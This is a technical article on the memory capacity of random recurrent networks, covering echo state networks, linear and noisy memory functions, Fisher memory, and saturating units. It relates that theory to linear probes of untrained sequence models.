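# Memory capacity of random recurrent networks and what probes can decode from untrained sequence models

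## What memory capacity and probes measure

A recurrent neural network is a network of simple units that processes a sequence one element at a time. At each step, every unit takes a weighted sum of the new input and the units' activities from the previous step. It usually passes that sum through a squashing function such as tanh, and the result is its new activity. The network's state is the vector of all these activities at one time step. Since each state depends on the previous one, it carries traces of earlier inputs, even in an untrained network.

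Memory capacity measures how much of a network's past input a weighted sum of its state can recover. The concept comes from research on networks with random weights. A probe is a small model that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network, often a language model, to find out what they can decode from it. The two ideas developed in separate literatures, but on an untrained recurrent network they are almost the same measurement.

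### Reservoirs and readouts

Write x(t) for the state, a vector of N activities, and z(t) for the input at time t. The network's update is then

x(t) = f(W·x(t−1) + W_in·z(t)),

where the matrix W holds the weights between units, W_in holds the weights from the input, and f acts on each unit separately. Ordinary training adjusts all of these weights. In reservoir computing the designer draws W and W_in at random and leaves them alone; the random network is the reservoir. The only part that anyone fits is the readout, a map from the state to some target. In the linear case it is a weighted sum, w·x(t), with the weights w chosen to make the mean squared error as small as possible. That is plain linear regression, though practitioners often use ridge regression, which also penalises large weights, as Wringe, Trefzer and Stepney (2024) note in *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks*.

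One of the idea's two origins is Jaeger (2001), *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, which presented it as a way to train recurrent networks with little computation. In the first example, a sine wave drives 100 randomly connected tanh units, and the readout has to produce half the seventh power of the sine. This target needs no memory, since it depends only on the current input. Jaeger ran the network for 300 steps, discarded the first 100, fitted the output weights to the rest, and got a test error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The name comes from the same report, which describes the random network as a rich "reservoir" of dynamics that the output weights can use.

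Maass, Natschläger and Markram (2002) arrived at the idea independently, from neuroscience, in *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States*. Their model, the liquid state machine, uses simulated spiking neurons. They explain it by analogy with pebbles dropped into a liquid, where the ripples at any moment reflect both the latest pebble and earlier ones. They make the readout "memory-less", meaning that it has access only to the present state, so whatever it recovers about earlier inputs must already be in that state. Wringe and colleagues list a bucket of water among the physical systems that have served as reservoirs.

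### Probes

Probing developed in research on language. In the procedure that Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers run sentences through a model trained for some task and record the activity at one of its layers. They then train a separate classifier to predict a property of the input from those recordings, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and report its accuracy. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and asked, among other things, whether a classifier could predict syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activity. Belinkov writes that when the classifier does well, researchers usually conclude that the model has *learned* information relevant to the property.

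A probe's score depends on how its target is defined as well as on the model. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on this network reached 62–75% accuracy when distinguishing black stones from white ones, but 99% when distinguishing "my stone" from "your stone".

To probe an untrained recurrent network, a researcher runs sequences through the network with its random weights fixed, records its states, and fits a linear map from the states to some property of the sequence. These are the same steps as Jaeger's procedure, with the network as the reservoir and the probe as its readout.

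Reservoir researchers mostly predict real numbers and report squared error, while probes typically choose between categories and are scored by accuracy. These differences in target and loss disappear when reservoirs are used on text. In *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* (2025), a fixed random network takes in characters, and a linear readout scores every character in the vocabulary. The readout is trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, so it is effectively a linear probe for the next character.

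In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) used ten standard probing tasks to test an untrained echo state network, Jaeger's kind of reservoir. They fed it pre-trained word vectors, ran it over each sentence in both directions, and kept each unit's maximum over the sentence. They then trained only a classifier for each task. When the task was to sort sentences into six length bins, the random network scored 78.8%, compared with 80.6% for InferSent, a trained sentence encoder, and 64.4% for a random projection of the same size that ignored word order. Another task was to detect whether two adjacent words had been swapped. The random network scored 62.9%, above InferSent's 57.3% but below the 69.4% of SkipThought, another trained encoder. The order-blind projection scored 49.8%, about chance. Untrained LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, also beat the order-blind projection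 on both tasks.

This experiment used trained word vectors, so it doesn't test a wholly untrained system. But the sensitivity to word order must come from the recurrence, because the order-blind projection used the same vectors and showed no such sensitivity.

### The echo state property

A state reliably records the input only if it doesn't also depend on the network's starting state. Jaeger's condition for this is the echo state property, which means that the current state x(t) is determined by the input history alone, that is, by z(t), z(t−1), z(t−2) and so on. Equivalently, if two copies of the network start in different states and receive the same input, the difference between them dies out. Jaeger discarded the first 100 steps for this reason. *The internal model principle in reservoir computing* (2026) still lists the property as a basic requirement of the field.

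In a linear network, where f is the identity, the input is the same for both copies and cancels, so each step multiplies the difference between them by W. The difference shrinks to zero from every starting point, as the condition requires, exactly when the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

For tanh units, Jaeger proved that the echo state property holds if the largest singular value of W (the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector) is below 1, and that it fails if the spectral radius is above 1 and zero is a possible input. He had no proof for the cases in between, but in his experience networks with a spectral radius slightly below 1 behaved well.

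Whether the property holds also depends on the input. In his smallest example, a single tanh unit feeds back into itself with weight 2. Without input, it settles at about +0.96 or −0.96 depending on its start, so the property fails. If the input always lies between 3 and 4, the unit stays on the flatter part of the tanh curve, where the slope is at most 0.42. Each step then multiplies a difference between two copies by at most 2 × 0.42 = 0.84, so the property holds.

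The echo state property doesn't guarantee any memory of past inputs. If W is zero, the network has the property, but its state depends only on the current input.

### Memory function and memory capacity

One can measure a recurrent network's memory by fitting a readout to reproduce past inputs. Jaeger (2002) did this in *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks*, using a network with 20 tanh units and a spectral radius of 0.8. The input at each step was a new random number between −0.5 and 0.5. He fitted four readouts to the same network states to reproduce the inputs from 4, 8, 16 and 20 steps earlier. The number of steps back is called the lag, so the current input has lag 0.

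The mean squared errors on new data were 0.0000047 at lag 4, 0.00070 at lag 8, 0.040 at lag 16 and 0.12 at lag 20. A readout that always outputs zero would have an error equal to the variance of the input, which is 1/12 or about 0.083. The trained readout therefore recovered practically all of the variance at lag 4, about 99% at lag 8 and about half at lag 16. At lag 20 it did worse than always outputting zero. The likely reason is overfitting, since the readout had 20 weights and only 200 training steps, and the state held little information about an input that old.

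The memory function makes this comparison into a definition. At lag k it is

MC(k) = 1 − min_w E[(z(t−k) − w·x(t))²] / Var(z),

that is, 1 minus the smallest mean squared error of any linear readout, divided by the variance of the input. It is 1 if a linear readout can recover the input at that lag perfectly and 0 if it can do no better than a constant. Memory capacity is the sum over all lags,

MC = MC(0) + MC(1) + MC(2) + …

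*Memory of recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2024) uses this form. Jaeger's original version used the squared correlation between the old input and the readout's output, which is equivalent for the best linear readout, but started the sum at lag 1. Figures from the two conventions can therefore differ by as much as 1. This difference is large for a very small network but negligible for a large one, since the capacity can reach but not exceed the number of units.

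The definition uses the exact average error, which an experimenter has to estimate from a finite run. Ballarin and colleagues show that the standard estimate of capacity is too high at long lags, by roughly N/(T−k) at lag k for N units and T time steps. With 100 units and 1,000 steps, the excess is at least 0.1 at each of these lags, even where the state holds no information about the input, and it adds up because total capacity is a sum over many lags. Probe scores can also be too high for this reason when the recordings are few and the states large.

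The usual theory also assumes that the inputs are single numbers, independent from one step to the next. The score measures memory only if the inputs are independent. If neighbouring inputs have correlation ρ, a network with W = 0 has a state that reflects only the current input. A linear readout still recovers a share ρ² of the variance of the previous input, because the current input is evidence about it. Words in text often give evidence about their neighbours too, so a probe could guess "New" as the previous word from a state that held only the word "York". Words are also symbols rather than quantities, so results on memory capacity don't carry over to language models without further work.

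### One unit, worked in full

The smallest possible case already shows how memory capacity behaves. Take one linear unit with feedback weight a, where a lies between −1 and 1, and independent inputs with mean zero and variance σ²:

x(t) = a·x(t−1) + z(t).

Replacing x(t−1) by its own formula, again and again, gives

x(t) = z(t) + a·z(t−1) + a²·z(t−2) + …

The state is a weighted sum of all past inputs, with smaller weights on older inputs. Since the inputs are independent, the variances of the terms add up to Var(x) = σ²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−a²). The covariance of the state with the input at lag k is a^k·σ², because the other terms are independent of that input.

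A readout w·x(t) for lag k therefore has the mean squared error

σ² − 2w·a^k·σ² + w²·σ²/(1−a²).

This is smallest at w = (1−a²)·a^k, where it equals σ²·[1 − (1−a²)·a^(2k)]. Dividing by σ² and subtracting from 1 leaves the memory function:

MC(k) = (1−a²)·a^(2k).

The terms form a geometric series, and their sum is (1−a²)/(1−a²) = 1 whatever the value of a.

| Feedback weight a | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | All lags |
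|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1 |

A larger feedback weight spreads the same total memory over more lags, which makes recall of recent inputs worse. At a = 0.9, a linear readout recovers only 19% of the variance of the current input, because the older inputs in the sum act as noise.

These numbers measure what a linear readout can extract, which may be far less than the state contains. For example, if each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a = 0.5, and the unit starts at zero, then the state after the inputs +1, −1, +1 is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The best linear readout for lag 1 multiplies this by 0.375 and returns 0.28, although the input at that lag was −1.

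A nonlinear readout can do much better. The state is positive, so the last input was +1. Subtracting that input and doubling the remainder gives the previous state, −0.5, which is negative, so the input before was −1. Repeating the step gives the first input, +1. In principle this works for a history of any length, although in practice rounding or noise will make the older inputs impossible to recover.

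So neither a low memory function nor a failed linear probe proves that the information is gone. Belinkov reports that researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some favour the most powerful probe available, since it gives the best estimate of the information present. Others prefer simple probes, because a powerful one may succeed by memorising patterns in its training data or inferring features that the model doesn't use.

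### The question for probes

A probe's success is harder to interpret than its failure. Decoding the previous word from a trained model's state reveals little about training if a random network of the same design would also have held that word. Belinkov's survey cites several studies in which probes decoded a good deal from randomised versions of a model, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing any finding on a trained network against the same architecture with random weights. For recurrent networks, memory theory can sometimes predict this baseline before the comparison is run, from the number of units, the weights and the kind of input.

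## Linear random networks, without and with noise

The single linear unit in the last example had a memory capacity of 1 whatever its feedback weight. The same calculation with matrices in place of numbers gives N linear units a capacity of exactly N for almost any random weights. This result assumes exact arithmetic, unlimited data and no noise. A linear readout fitted under realistic conditions recovers less, sometimes far less, and the loss depends on what kind of random matrix W is.

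### Why the total is N

When the input is a single number, the input weights W_in form one vector, written v from here on. The update is x(t) = W·x(t−1) + v·z(t), and expanding it as for the single unit gives

x(t) = v·z(t) + Wv·z(t−1) + W²v·z(t−2) + …

Each past input adds a fixed vector to the state, scaled by that input's value. For the input at lag k, the vector is pₖ = Wᵏv. The readout has to recover the coefficient of one of these vectors from their sum.

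Assume independent inputs with mean zero and variance 1. The covariance of the state with the input at lag k is then pₖ, and the covariance matrix of the state is C = p₀p₀ᵀ + p₁p₁ᵀ + p₂p₂ᵀ + … A readout w has a mean squared error of 1 − 2w·pₖ + wᵀCw. If C has an inverse, this is smallest at w = C⁻¹pₖ, which leaves

MC(k) = pₖᵀ C⁻¹ pₖ.

For one unit with feedback weight a, pₖ is aᵏ and C is 1/(1−a²), so the formula returns the earlier result.

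The total follows in one line. The number pₖᵀC⁻¹pₖ equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix C⁻¹pₖpₖᵀ, and traces add up, so

MC = tr(C⁻¹p₀p₀ᵀ) + tr(C⁻¹p₁p₁ᵀ) + … = tr(C⁻¹C) = tr(I) = N.

This is the proof that Ballarin and colleagues give. Nothing about W survives in the answer except that C must have an inverse.

Adding a second unit can raise the capacity from 1 to 2, even if the two units are unconnected. If their feedback weights are 0.5 and 0.9 and both receive the input with weight 1, a readout can recover 75% of the variance of the current input from the first unit alone and 19% from the second alone. From both together, it can recover 80% at lag 0, 20% at lag 1, 13% at lag 2 and 12% at lag 3, and the shares over all lags add up to 2. If both feedback weights were 0.5, the units would always hold the same number, so C would have no inverse and the capacity would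 stay at 1.

The sum rule fixes the total but not how it is spread over the lags. Ballarin and colleagues calculate the memory function for a ring, in which each unit passes its activity to the next and the last passes it back to the first. With 10 units and activity multiplied by 0.9 at each step, the memory function is 0.88 at each lag from 0 to 9, 0.11 at each lag from 10 to 19, and about 0.01 at each lag from 20 to 29.

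### When random weights reach the total

In 2002 Jaeger showed that a linear network reaches capacity N exactly when the vectors v, Wv, …, Wᴺ⁻¹v are linearly independent. Control theorists call the matrix with these columns the controllability matrix. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the input can push the state. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*, proved more generally that, under mild conditions on W, the capacity equals this rank. Their proof replaces the network with a smaller one. Every higher power of W is a linear combination of the first N powers, so if the rank is r, the state never leaves an r-dimensional subspace. A network with r units can then reproduce everything a readout could get from the original, and applying the sum rule to this smaller network gives a capacity of r.

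If W has a full set of eigenvectors, the rank is N when the eigenvalues all differ and v has a component along every eigenvector. Random weights give rank N with probability 1 if each is drawn independently from a distribution that gives no single value a positive probability. The determinant of the controllability matrix is a polynomial in the weights, and some choices of weights, such as a simple chain of units, make it non-zero. It therefore vanishes only on a set of zero volume. A sparse W, with many weights exactly zero, falls outside this theorem, though it may still reach rank N.

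Ballarin and colleagues also proved that when the capacity is N, the choice of v has no effect on the memory function. In the coordinates of the eigenvectors, v only rescales each component of the state, and the readout can undo the rescaling. Without noise, the eigenvalues of W alone therefore determine the memory function, so an ideal probe should score the same on two untrained linear networks with the same eigenvalues, even if their weights differ.

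### Why measured capacities miss N

Published measurements of memory capacity are often below or above N. Ballarin and colleagues attribute this to numerical errors. They think the same errors explain why several earlier studies recommended sparse or ring-shaped matrices to raise the capacity of linear networks.

One cause is that the vectors pₖ are nearly linearly dependent. For example, the two-unit network with feedback weights of 0.5 and 0.51 has a capacity of exactly 2, but everything the second unit adds lies in the difference between the two activities. Each unit's activity has a standard deviation of about 1.16, while the difference has one of 0.017, so rounding or noise of that size would wipe it out.

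In a larger network this happens many times over. Each vector pₖ has a new part, which is the component orthogonal to all the earlier vectors. Ballarin and colleagues found in simulations that the length of this part is close to the product of the k largest absolute eigenvalues. A large matrix with independent random entries has eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc. For 100 units and a spectral radius of 0.9, the length is then about 3 × 10⁻⁶ by lag 50 and 3 × 10⁻²⁵ by lag 99. The covariance matrix C contains the squares of these lengths, which fall below the precision of double-precision arithmetic soon after lag 60, so a program that inverts C directly will get the remaining lags wrong. For an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths) scaled to the same spectral radius, the length at lag 99 is still around 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the calculation works.

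Their remedy avoids the inverse by computing an orthonormal basis for the histories that the state can distinguish and reading the memory function off it. They average the results over 1,000 random choices of v, which is legitimate because v makes no difference in theory. The resulting curves add up to N, as they must because the method builds in N basis vectors. The useful output is therefore the shape of the curve, since the total doesn't independently check the theory.

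A separate problem is that finite data bias the estimated capacity upward when the same data are used to fit and score the readout. In one of the paper's simulations, with a scaled orthogonal network of 100 units and about 500 lags, this bias still adds about 4 to the capacity after 10,000 steps. On fresh data, an overfitted readout instead scores too low, as Jaeger's did at lag 20.

A third difficulty is that the readout weights can be very large. The simplest network with capacity N is the shift register, a chain in which each unit passes its activity to the next and the last one discards it. If every step multiplies the activity by 0.9, the hundredth unit holds the input from lag 99 at 0.00003 times its original size, and the readout must multiply it by about 34,000 to restore it. With independent random entries in W, the weights needed at long lags are far larger.

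### What a regularized probe can recover

Researchers usually limit the weights of a probe, and this changes the sum rule in a way that one can work out exactly. Suppose the fit minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the squared length of w, as ridge regression does. The solution is w = (C + λI)⁻¹pₖ. Adding up the share of variance that this readout recovers at every lag gives, in place of N,

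MC_λ = [1 − λ²/(μ₁+λ)²] + … + [1 − λ²/(μ_N+λ)²],

where μ₁, …, μ_N are the eigenvalues of C, that is, the variances of the state along its N principal axes. An axis whose variance is far above λ counts as almost 1. One whose variance equals λ counts as 0.75, and one with a hundredth of that variance counts as 0.02. A regularized probe therefore measures roughly how many axes of the state vary more than the penalty allows for. For the same reason, as Ballarin and colleagues note, regularization is no cure for the numerical problem: it changes the quantity one is trying to compute.

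The loss can be drastic. Haruna and Nakajima (2026), in *Memory Uncertainty Relation and Harmonic Memory in Random Recurrent Networks*, study a related method that discards every principal axis with variance below a threshold and fits the readout to the rest. One of their examples is a shift register with 800 units, in which 90% of an input's variance survives each step. With an input variance of 1 and a threshold of 0.1, only the first 22 units vary enough to pass, so the capacity drops from 800 to 22, even though the state holds all 800 inputs and there is no noise.

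For a probe of an untrained linear network, N is thus an upper bound on the score but seldom a good prediction of it. Predicting the score also requires the eigenvalues of C, the penalty and the number of recorded states. If a probe fails at long lags, the cause may be its penalty rather than a limit of the network.

### Adding noise

Noise imposes a limit that no choice of readout can avoid. White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, added independent noise of variance ε to every unit at every step. They kept the length of v at 1, so that the input enters the whole network with variance 1. The recurrence passes the noise along just as it does the input, and the state covariance becomes

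C = p₀p₀ᵀ + p₁p₁ᵀ + … + ε·Cₙ, with Cₙ = I + WWᵀ + W²(W²)ᵀ + …

The formula MC(k) = pₖᵀC⁻¹pₖ still holds, but the trace argument now gives a total of N − ε·tr(C⁻¹Cₙ). Since the total can be the sum of many small values of MC(k), White and colleagues also use a stricter measure, called the half-point here, which is the first lag at which the memory function falls below one half.

In the following, α stands for the share of an input's variance that survives one step. For a shift register the memory function is

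MC(k) = αᵏ / (αᵏ + ε(1−αᵏ⁺¹)/(1−α))

up to lag N−1, and zero afterwards. Raising α towards 1 always helps. With 400 units and ε = 0.0001, the half-point is at lag 263 for α = 0.98. As α approaches 1, the formula tends to 1/(1 + ε(k+1)), which is still 0.96 at lag 399.

A random orthogonal network has W = √α·O, where O is a random orthogonal matrix, and its spectral radius is √α. Unlike the shift register, it never discards anything. An input from more than N steps ago still turns around in the state, where it overlaps with newer ones because there are only N directions to share. White and colleagues could not solve this case exactly. They used an approximation in which the network gets a fresh random matrix at each step (the "annealed" approximation), and found

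MC(k) = qαᵏ / (1 + qαᵏ),

where the number q has to satisfy MC(0) + MC(1) + … = N·(1 − qε/(1−α)).

For N = 400, ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.98 (a spectral radius of 0.99), ε/(1−α) is 0.005, and solving the equation numerically gives q ≈ 88.5. The right-hand side is then 400 × (1 − 0.44), or about 223. Noise therefore removes about 177 of the 400 units of capacity, even though its variance per step, summed over all units, is only 1/25 of the input's. The table gives the memory function for this case and for two smaller values of α.

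| α | Spectral radius | Lag 0 | Lag 100 | Lag 200 | Lag 300 | Half-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.949 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 64 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 115 |
| 0.98 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 222 |

When α is small, old inputs shrink until they are too weak to distinguish from the noise. When α is very close to 1, noise accumulates and inputs from the distant past interfere even with recent ones. White and colleagues report that the half-point for this network size and noise level peaks at α = 0.98. Their formula alone gives a peak closer to 1, at α ≈ 0.994, with a half-point at about lag 330. But in their simulations the approximation began to break down once N(1−α) fell below about 10, and here that product is only 2.5, so the peak's exact position is uncertain.

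Adding units helps only up to a point if the noise per unit stays the same. For large N with ε and α held fixed, the memory function becomes αᵏ/(αᵏ + ε/(1−α)), which does not depend on N. For small ε, the best α is about 1 − 2.72ε, which puts the half-point at a lag of about 1/(2.72ε), or about 3,700 when ε = 0.0001. For the half-point to grow in proportion to N, both ε and 1−α must shrink like 1/N. Because v has length 1, each unit receives an average input variance of 1/N, so the condition on ε only requires a fixed signal-to-noise ratio in each unit.

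In these simulations, orthogonal networks also tolerated the removal of units once White and colleagues had refitted the readout, but a plain chain loses everything beyond the missing unit.

### Gaussian matrices do worse

Most untrained networks are neither orthogonal nor chains. The standard random matrix has independent Gaussian entries. White and colleagues found in simulations, but did not prove, that larger networks of this kind have longer memories, though not in proportion to N. They averaged over 50 matrices at each size, with α = 0.999 and a total noise variance Nε of 0.01. Values of α still closer to 1 made the memory function irregular and highly variable from one matrix to the next.

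The eigenvalues partly explain this. An orthogonal matrix scaled to a spectral radius of 0.99 has all 400 eigenvalues at that distance from zero, so all components of the state decay equally slowly. The eigenvalues of a Gaussian matrix spread over the whole disc, and only about 2% (8 of 400) exceed 0.98 in absolute value, so most components of the state fade within a few steps. Without noise, a readout could still separate the faint remains of these components, as the sum rule requires, using the enormous weights described above, but a little noise prevents this.

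The sum rule gives the same N for both networks, but a real probe should detect much longer memory in the orthogonal one. Comparing a trained recurrent network with a random baseline therefore requires knowing how the baseline's weights were drawn.

### Fisher memory

Two things obscure an old input: noise and the other inputs. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, isolated the effect of noise with a measure based on Fisher information, the statistician's measure of how sharply data determine an unknown quantity. Change the input at lag k by one unit and leave all the others alone. The average state moves by pₖ, while the noise scatters the state with covariance εCₙ. The Fisher memory at lag k is the squared size of the shift relative to that scatter:

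J(k) = pₖᵀ(εCₙ)⁻¹pₖ.

J(k) has the same form as the memory function, as Tiňo and Rodan (2012) point out in *Short Term Memory Quantifications in Input-Driven Linear Dynamical Systems*. But J(k) compares pₖ with the scatter due to noise alone, whereas the noise-free memory function compares it with the spread caused by the inputs. J(k) therefore doesn't depend on the input's statistics.

For the random orthogonal network, Cₙ = I/(1−α) and J(k) = (1−α)αᵏ/ε, which sums to 1/ε over all lags. Neither J(k) nor its sum depends on the number of units, and J(k) has the same shape over lags as for a single unit with feedback weight √α. Ganguli and colleagues proved that the total is the same for every normal matrix, meaning one with orthogonal eigenvectors. They state it as a capacity of exactly 1, in units where the noise variance is 1.

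Fisher memory J also sets an upper bound on the memory function. A readout given every other input could recover a fraction J/(1+J) of the target input's variance, and a readout without them can't do better. In the worked example with α = 0.98, J(200) is about 3.5, so the bound is 0.78. The memory function at that lag was 0.61, and the difference is due to interference from other inputs. The bound also explains why extra units eventually stop helping an orthogonal network at fixed noise. Recovering half the variance at a given lag requires J to be at least 1 there, and J totals only 1/ε across all lags, so at most 1/ε lags can meet that requirement.

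Non-normal networks can do better, by up to a factor of N. According to Ganguli and colleagues, reaching this bound takes a hidden chain that amplifies the signal over a time of order N, with input weights that match the chain. In the simplest case, which Ganguli later summarised in lecture slides, the total Fisher memory of a chain of N units stays bounded when each step shrinks the signal, grows like log N when each step preserves it, and grows like N when each step amplifies it. Amplification helps because the signal becomes large before the noise of the later steps joins it. The chain remains stable because activity leaves at its end and never returns. But if each step multiplies the variance by 1.1, the last of 400 units has more than 10¹⁶ times the signal variance of the first, which no network with saturating units could carry. Independent random weights are also very unlikely to produce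 such a chain with matching input weights, so this route to long memory matters more for trained or designed networks than for baselines.

### A floor under the memory function

The uncertainty relation of Haruna and Nakajima supplies a lower bound to go with these ceilings. Consider a cruder readout than the best one. It points straight along pₖ, the direction in which the old input lies, and adjusts only its overall scale. The share of variance it recovers is

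h(k) = |pₖ|² / (variance of the state in the direction of pₖ).

The best linear readout can do no worse, so MC(k) ≥ h(k). The inequality also follows from splitting pₖ among the principal axes of the state. MC(k) is then a weighted arithmetic mean and h(k) the harmonic mean of the same numbers, and the harmonic mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. Haruna and Nakajima therefore call h(k) the harmonic memory. They call the inequality an uncertainty relation because the memory at lag k and the relative fluctuation 1/h(k) cannot both be small.

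In the two-unit network with feedback weights 0.5 and 0.9, the crude readout recovers 39% of the variance at lag 0, while the best readout recovers 80%. The input drives both units equally, but the slower unit also carries a lot of old input, so the best readout gives the faster unit more weight. At lag 1, the crude readout recovers 18% and the best 20%.

In a shift register the two readouts coincide, because each input has its own direction. In simulations of random orthogonal networks with up to 1,600 units, the gap between the readouts closed as N grew. In Gaussian networks with noise, the gap appears to remain even for large N, so accounting for correlations between units improves the readout.

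The crude readout needs no matrix inverse and is less prone to false positives. With 800 units, α = 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.01, it reduced the finite-data bias of h(k) at long lags to 66% of the usual amount in orthogonal networks and to 22% in Gaussian ones.

Haruna and Nakajima found that noise can raise the measured capacity when combined with the variance threshold described earlier. In the shift register with 800 units, noise of variance 0.01 per unit raises it from 22 to about 24.6. The noise lifts the variance of the remote units above the threshold, so the readout can use the traces of input they hold. The effect disappears if one fixes the number of axes instead of the threshold. They argue that it still reveals something about the network, because Gaussian networks show it more weakly than orthogonal ones. This matters for probing mainly because a score can rise when noise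 interacts with preprocessing, even though the state has become a worse record of the input.

They also defend memory capacity against the complaint that it can't distinguish linear networks, since nearly all of them reach N. They suggest looking at the whole memory function and at networks with noise. The orthogonal and Gaussian cases support this, because their usable memories differ widely with noise even though their total capacities match without it.

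### Correlated inputs

All of this assumed inputs that are independent of one another. If they are correlated, the sum of the memory function can exceed N. Gonon and colleagues proved that it is at most

N·(1 + 2|r₁| + 2|r₂| + …),

where rⱼ is the correlation between inputs j steps apart. The bound holds for nonlinear networks too, provided the covariance matrix of the state has an inverse. In a numerical example with 15 linear units and a spectral radius of 0.9, the capacity was 15 for independent inputs and rose steadily with the correlation, though it stayed below the bound.

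The increase doesn't mean that the network stores inputs better. Marzen (2017), in *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, gives exact formulas for a single unit whose inputs have correlation e^(−0.1j) at a distance of j steps. With a feedback weight of zero, the capacity is 5.5, and all but 1 of this comes from guessing earlier inputs from the latest one. As the feedback weight approaches 1, the capacity rises to about 20, Gonon and colleagues' bound for this input. The state is then close to an average over the entire past, so a readout recovers only a tiny share of the variance of any one input, and the capacity is high because it sums these shares over an enormous number of lags.

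Marzen's main point is about predictive capacity, which she defines by adding up how well a linear readout of the present state can forecast each future input. For the same unit, it is 4.5 with no feedback and falls to zero as the feedback weight approaches 1, where memory capacity is highest. This input is a special case, because its latest value already contains everything useful for a linear forecast. Some memory helps when the input mixes slow and fast correlations, (e^(−0.1j) + e^(−j))/2. The best feedback weight is then about 0.8, which gives a predictive capacity of about 1.65, practically the maximum for any linear method. Random linear networks needed about five units to match that single tuned unit reliably.

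A readout that receives only the current word, like Marzen's unit without feedback, is the natural baseline for judging what recurrence contributes to a probe's score on earlier words in a text. A score of 5.5 would look impressive to someone who expected a maximum of 1.

### Sparse inputs

Inputs can be sparse as well as correlated. In a sparse sequence, most values are zero, or become zero after a suitable change of basis, and a state with N units can then determine more than N past inputs. *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks* (Charles, Yin and Rozell, 2016) restates a 2014 theorem by Charles and other colleagues about a linear network with Gaussian input weights and random eigenvalues on the unit circle. For an input sequence of length L with only K non-zero coefficients, the number of units the theorem requires grows in proportion to K and only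 as the fifth power of log L.

The reason is easiest to see in the coordinates of the eigenvectors. An eigenvalue on the unit circle rotates each past input by a fixed angle per step without shrinking it. The corresponding component of the state is then the strength of one frequency in the input sequence, or one value of its Fourier transform. The whole state consists of N such values at random frequencies. Research on compressed sensing has shown that a small random sample of a sparse signal's frequencies is enough to reconstruct it, and the theorem adapts that result to show that two different sparse sequences always lead to clearly different states. The exception is an input made up of a few pure frequencies. Most components of the state would miss these, so the network again needs at least as many units as there are past values.

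This is consistent with the limit of N, which applies to linear readouts and uncorrelated inputs. The reconstruction here is nonlinear, and it requires knowing the basis in which the input is sparse. Among all sequences that could have produced the observed state, it picks the one whose coefficients in that basis have the smallest sum of absolute values. The echo state property fails when eigenvalues lie on the unit circle, so the result covers only sequences of fixed length that start from a known state.

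The theorem describes how the required network size grows, but it is of little use for networks of ordinary size. With natural logarithms, log⁵ L is larger than L until L reaches about 330,000, so unless the theorem's unspecified constant is very small, it guarantees recovery with fewer units than inputs only for extremely long sequences. Charles and colleagues extend the analysis to several simultaneous input streams, including streams that are correlated with each other instead of sparse. The number of units again has to grow with the amount of information in the input and only slowly with its raw length. A linear probe would find little of this extra memory, because recovering it requires both a nonlinear method and knowledge of the input's structure.

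## Networks with saturating units

A tanh unit turns 0.1 into 0.0997, so a network whose units receive only small sums behaves almost like a linear one, which has a capacity of N without noise. But tanh turns 3 into 0.995 and 4 into 0.999, so the output of a unit that receives large sums reflects little more than their sign. The memory of a tanh network therefore depends on the size of its inputs as well as on its weights.

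### Input size and capacity

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, proved that the same random network can have the highest possible capacity or almost none, depending on the scale of the input. They assume that inputs are independent and equally likely to be +σ or −σ, that the largest singular value of W is below 1, and that no input weight is zero. The activation function is an idealised tanh that is exactly linear for sums between −δ and δ, and equal to −1 for sums below −D and 1 for sums above D. For random weights, the capacity is N if σ is small enough and 1 if σ is large enough.

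If the inputs are small enough, the units never leave their linear range. In a linear network the state is v·z(t) + Wv·z(t−1) + …, and multiplying a vector by W leaves it at most s times as long. So no activity can exceed √N·c·σ/(1−s), where c is the largest input weight in absolute value. If σ is small enough that this bound is below δ, the network behaves exactly like a linear one and therefore has capacity N.

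When inputs are large enough, the network keeps no memory of earlier ones. Activities never exceed 1, so the recurrent weights can add at most √N·s to the sum that any unit receives. If σ times the smallest input weight exceeds this amount by more than D, every unit saturates, and its sign depends only on the current input. The state then takes one of two opposite values. A linear readout recovers the current input perfectly, but the state is independent of all earlier inputs, so the memory function is 1 at lag 0 and 0 at every other lag.

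Tanh meets these conditions only through rounding. In double precision, tanh(a) rounds to a when a is below about 10⁻⁸, and to 1 when a is above about 19. For a network of 30 units with s = 0.95 and standard Gaussian input weights, the proof would require inputs smaller than roughly 10⁻¹⁰ or larger than several hundred. Most networks operate between these extremes. Ballarin and colleagues simulated 30-unit networks in that range with three types of random matrix. For small inputs, memory capacity came close to its full value with some types, and it fell to 1 with all of them as the inputs grew.

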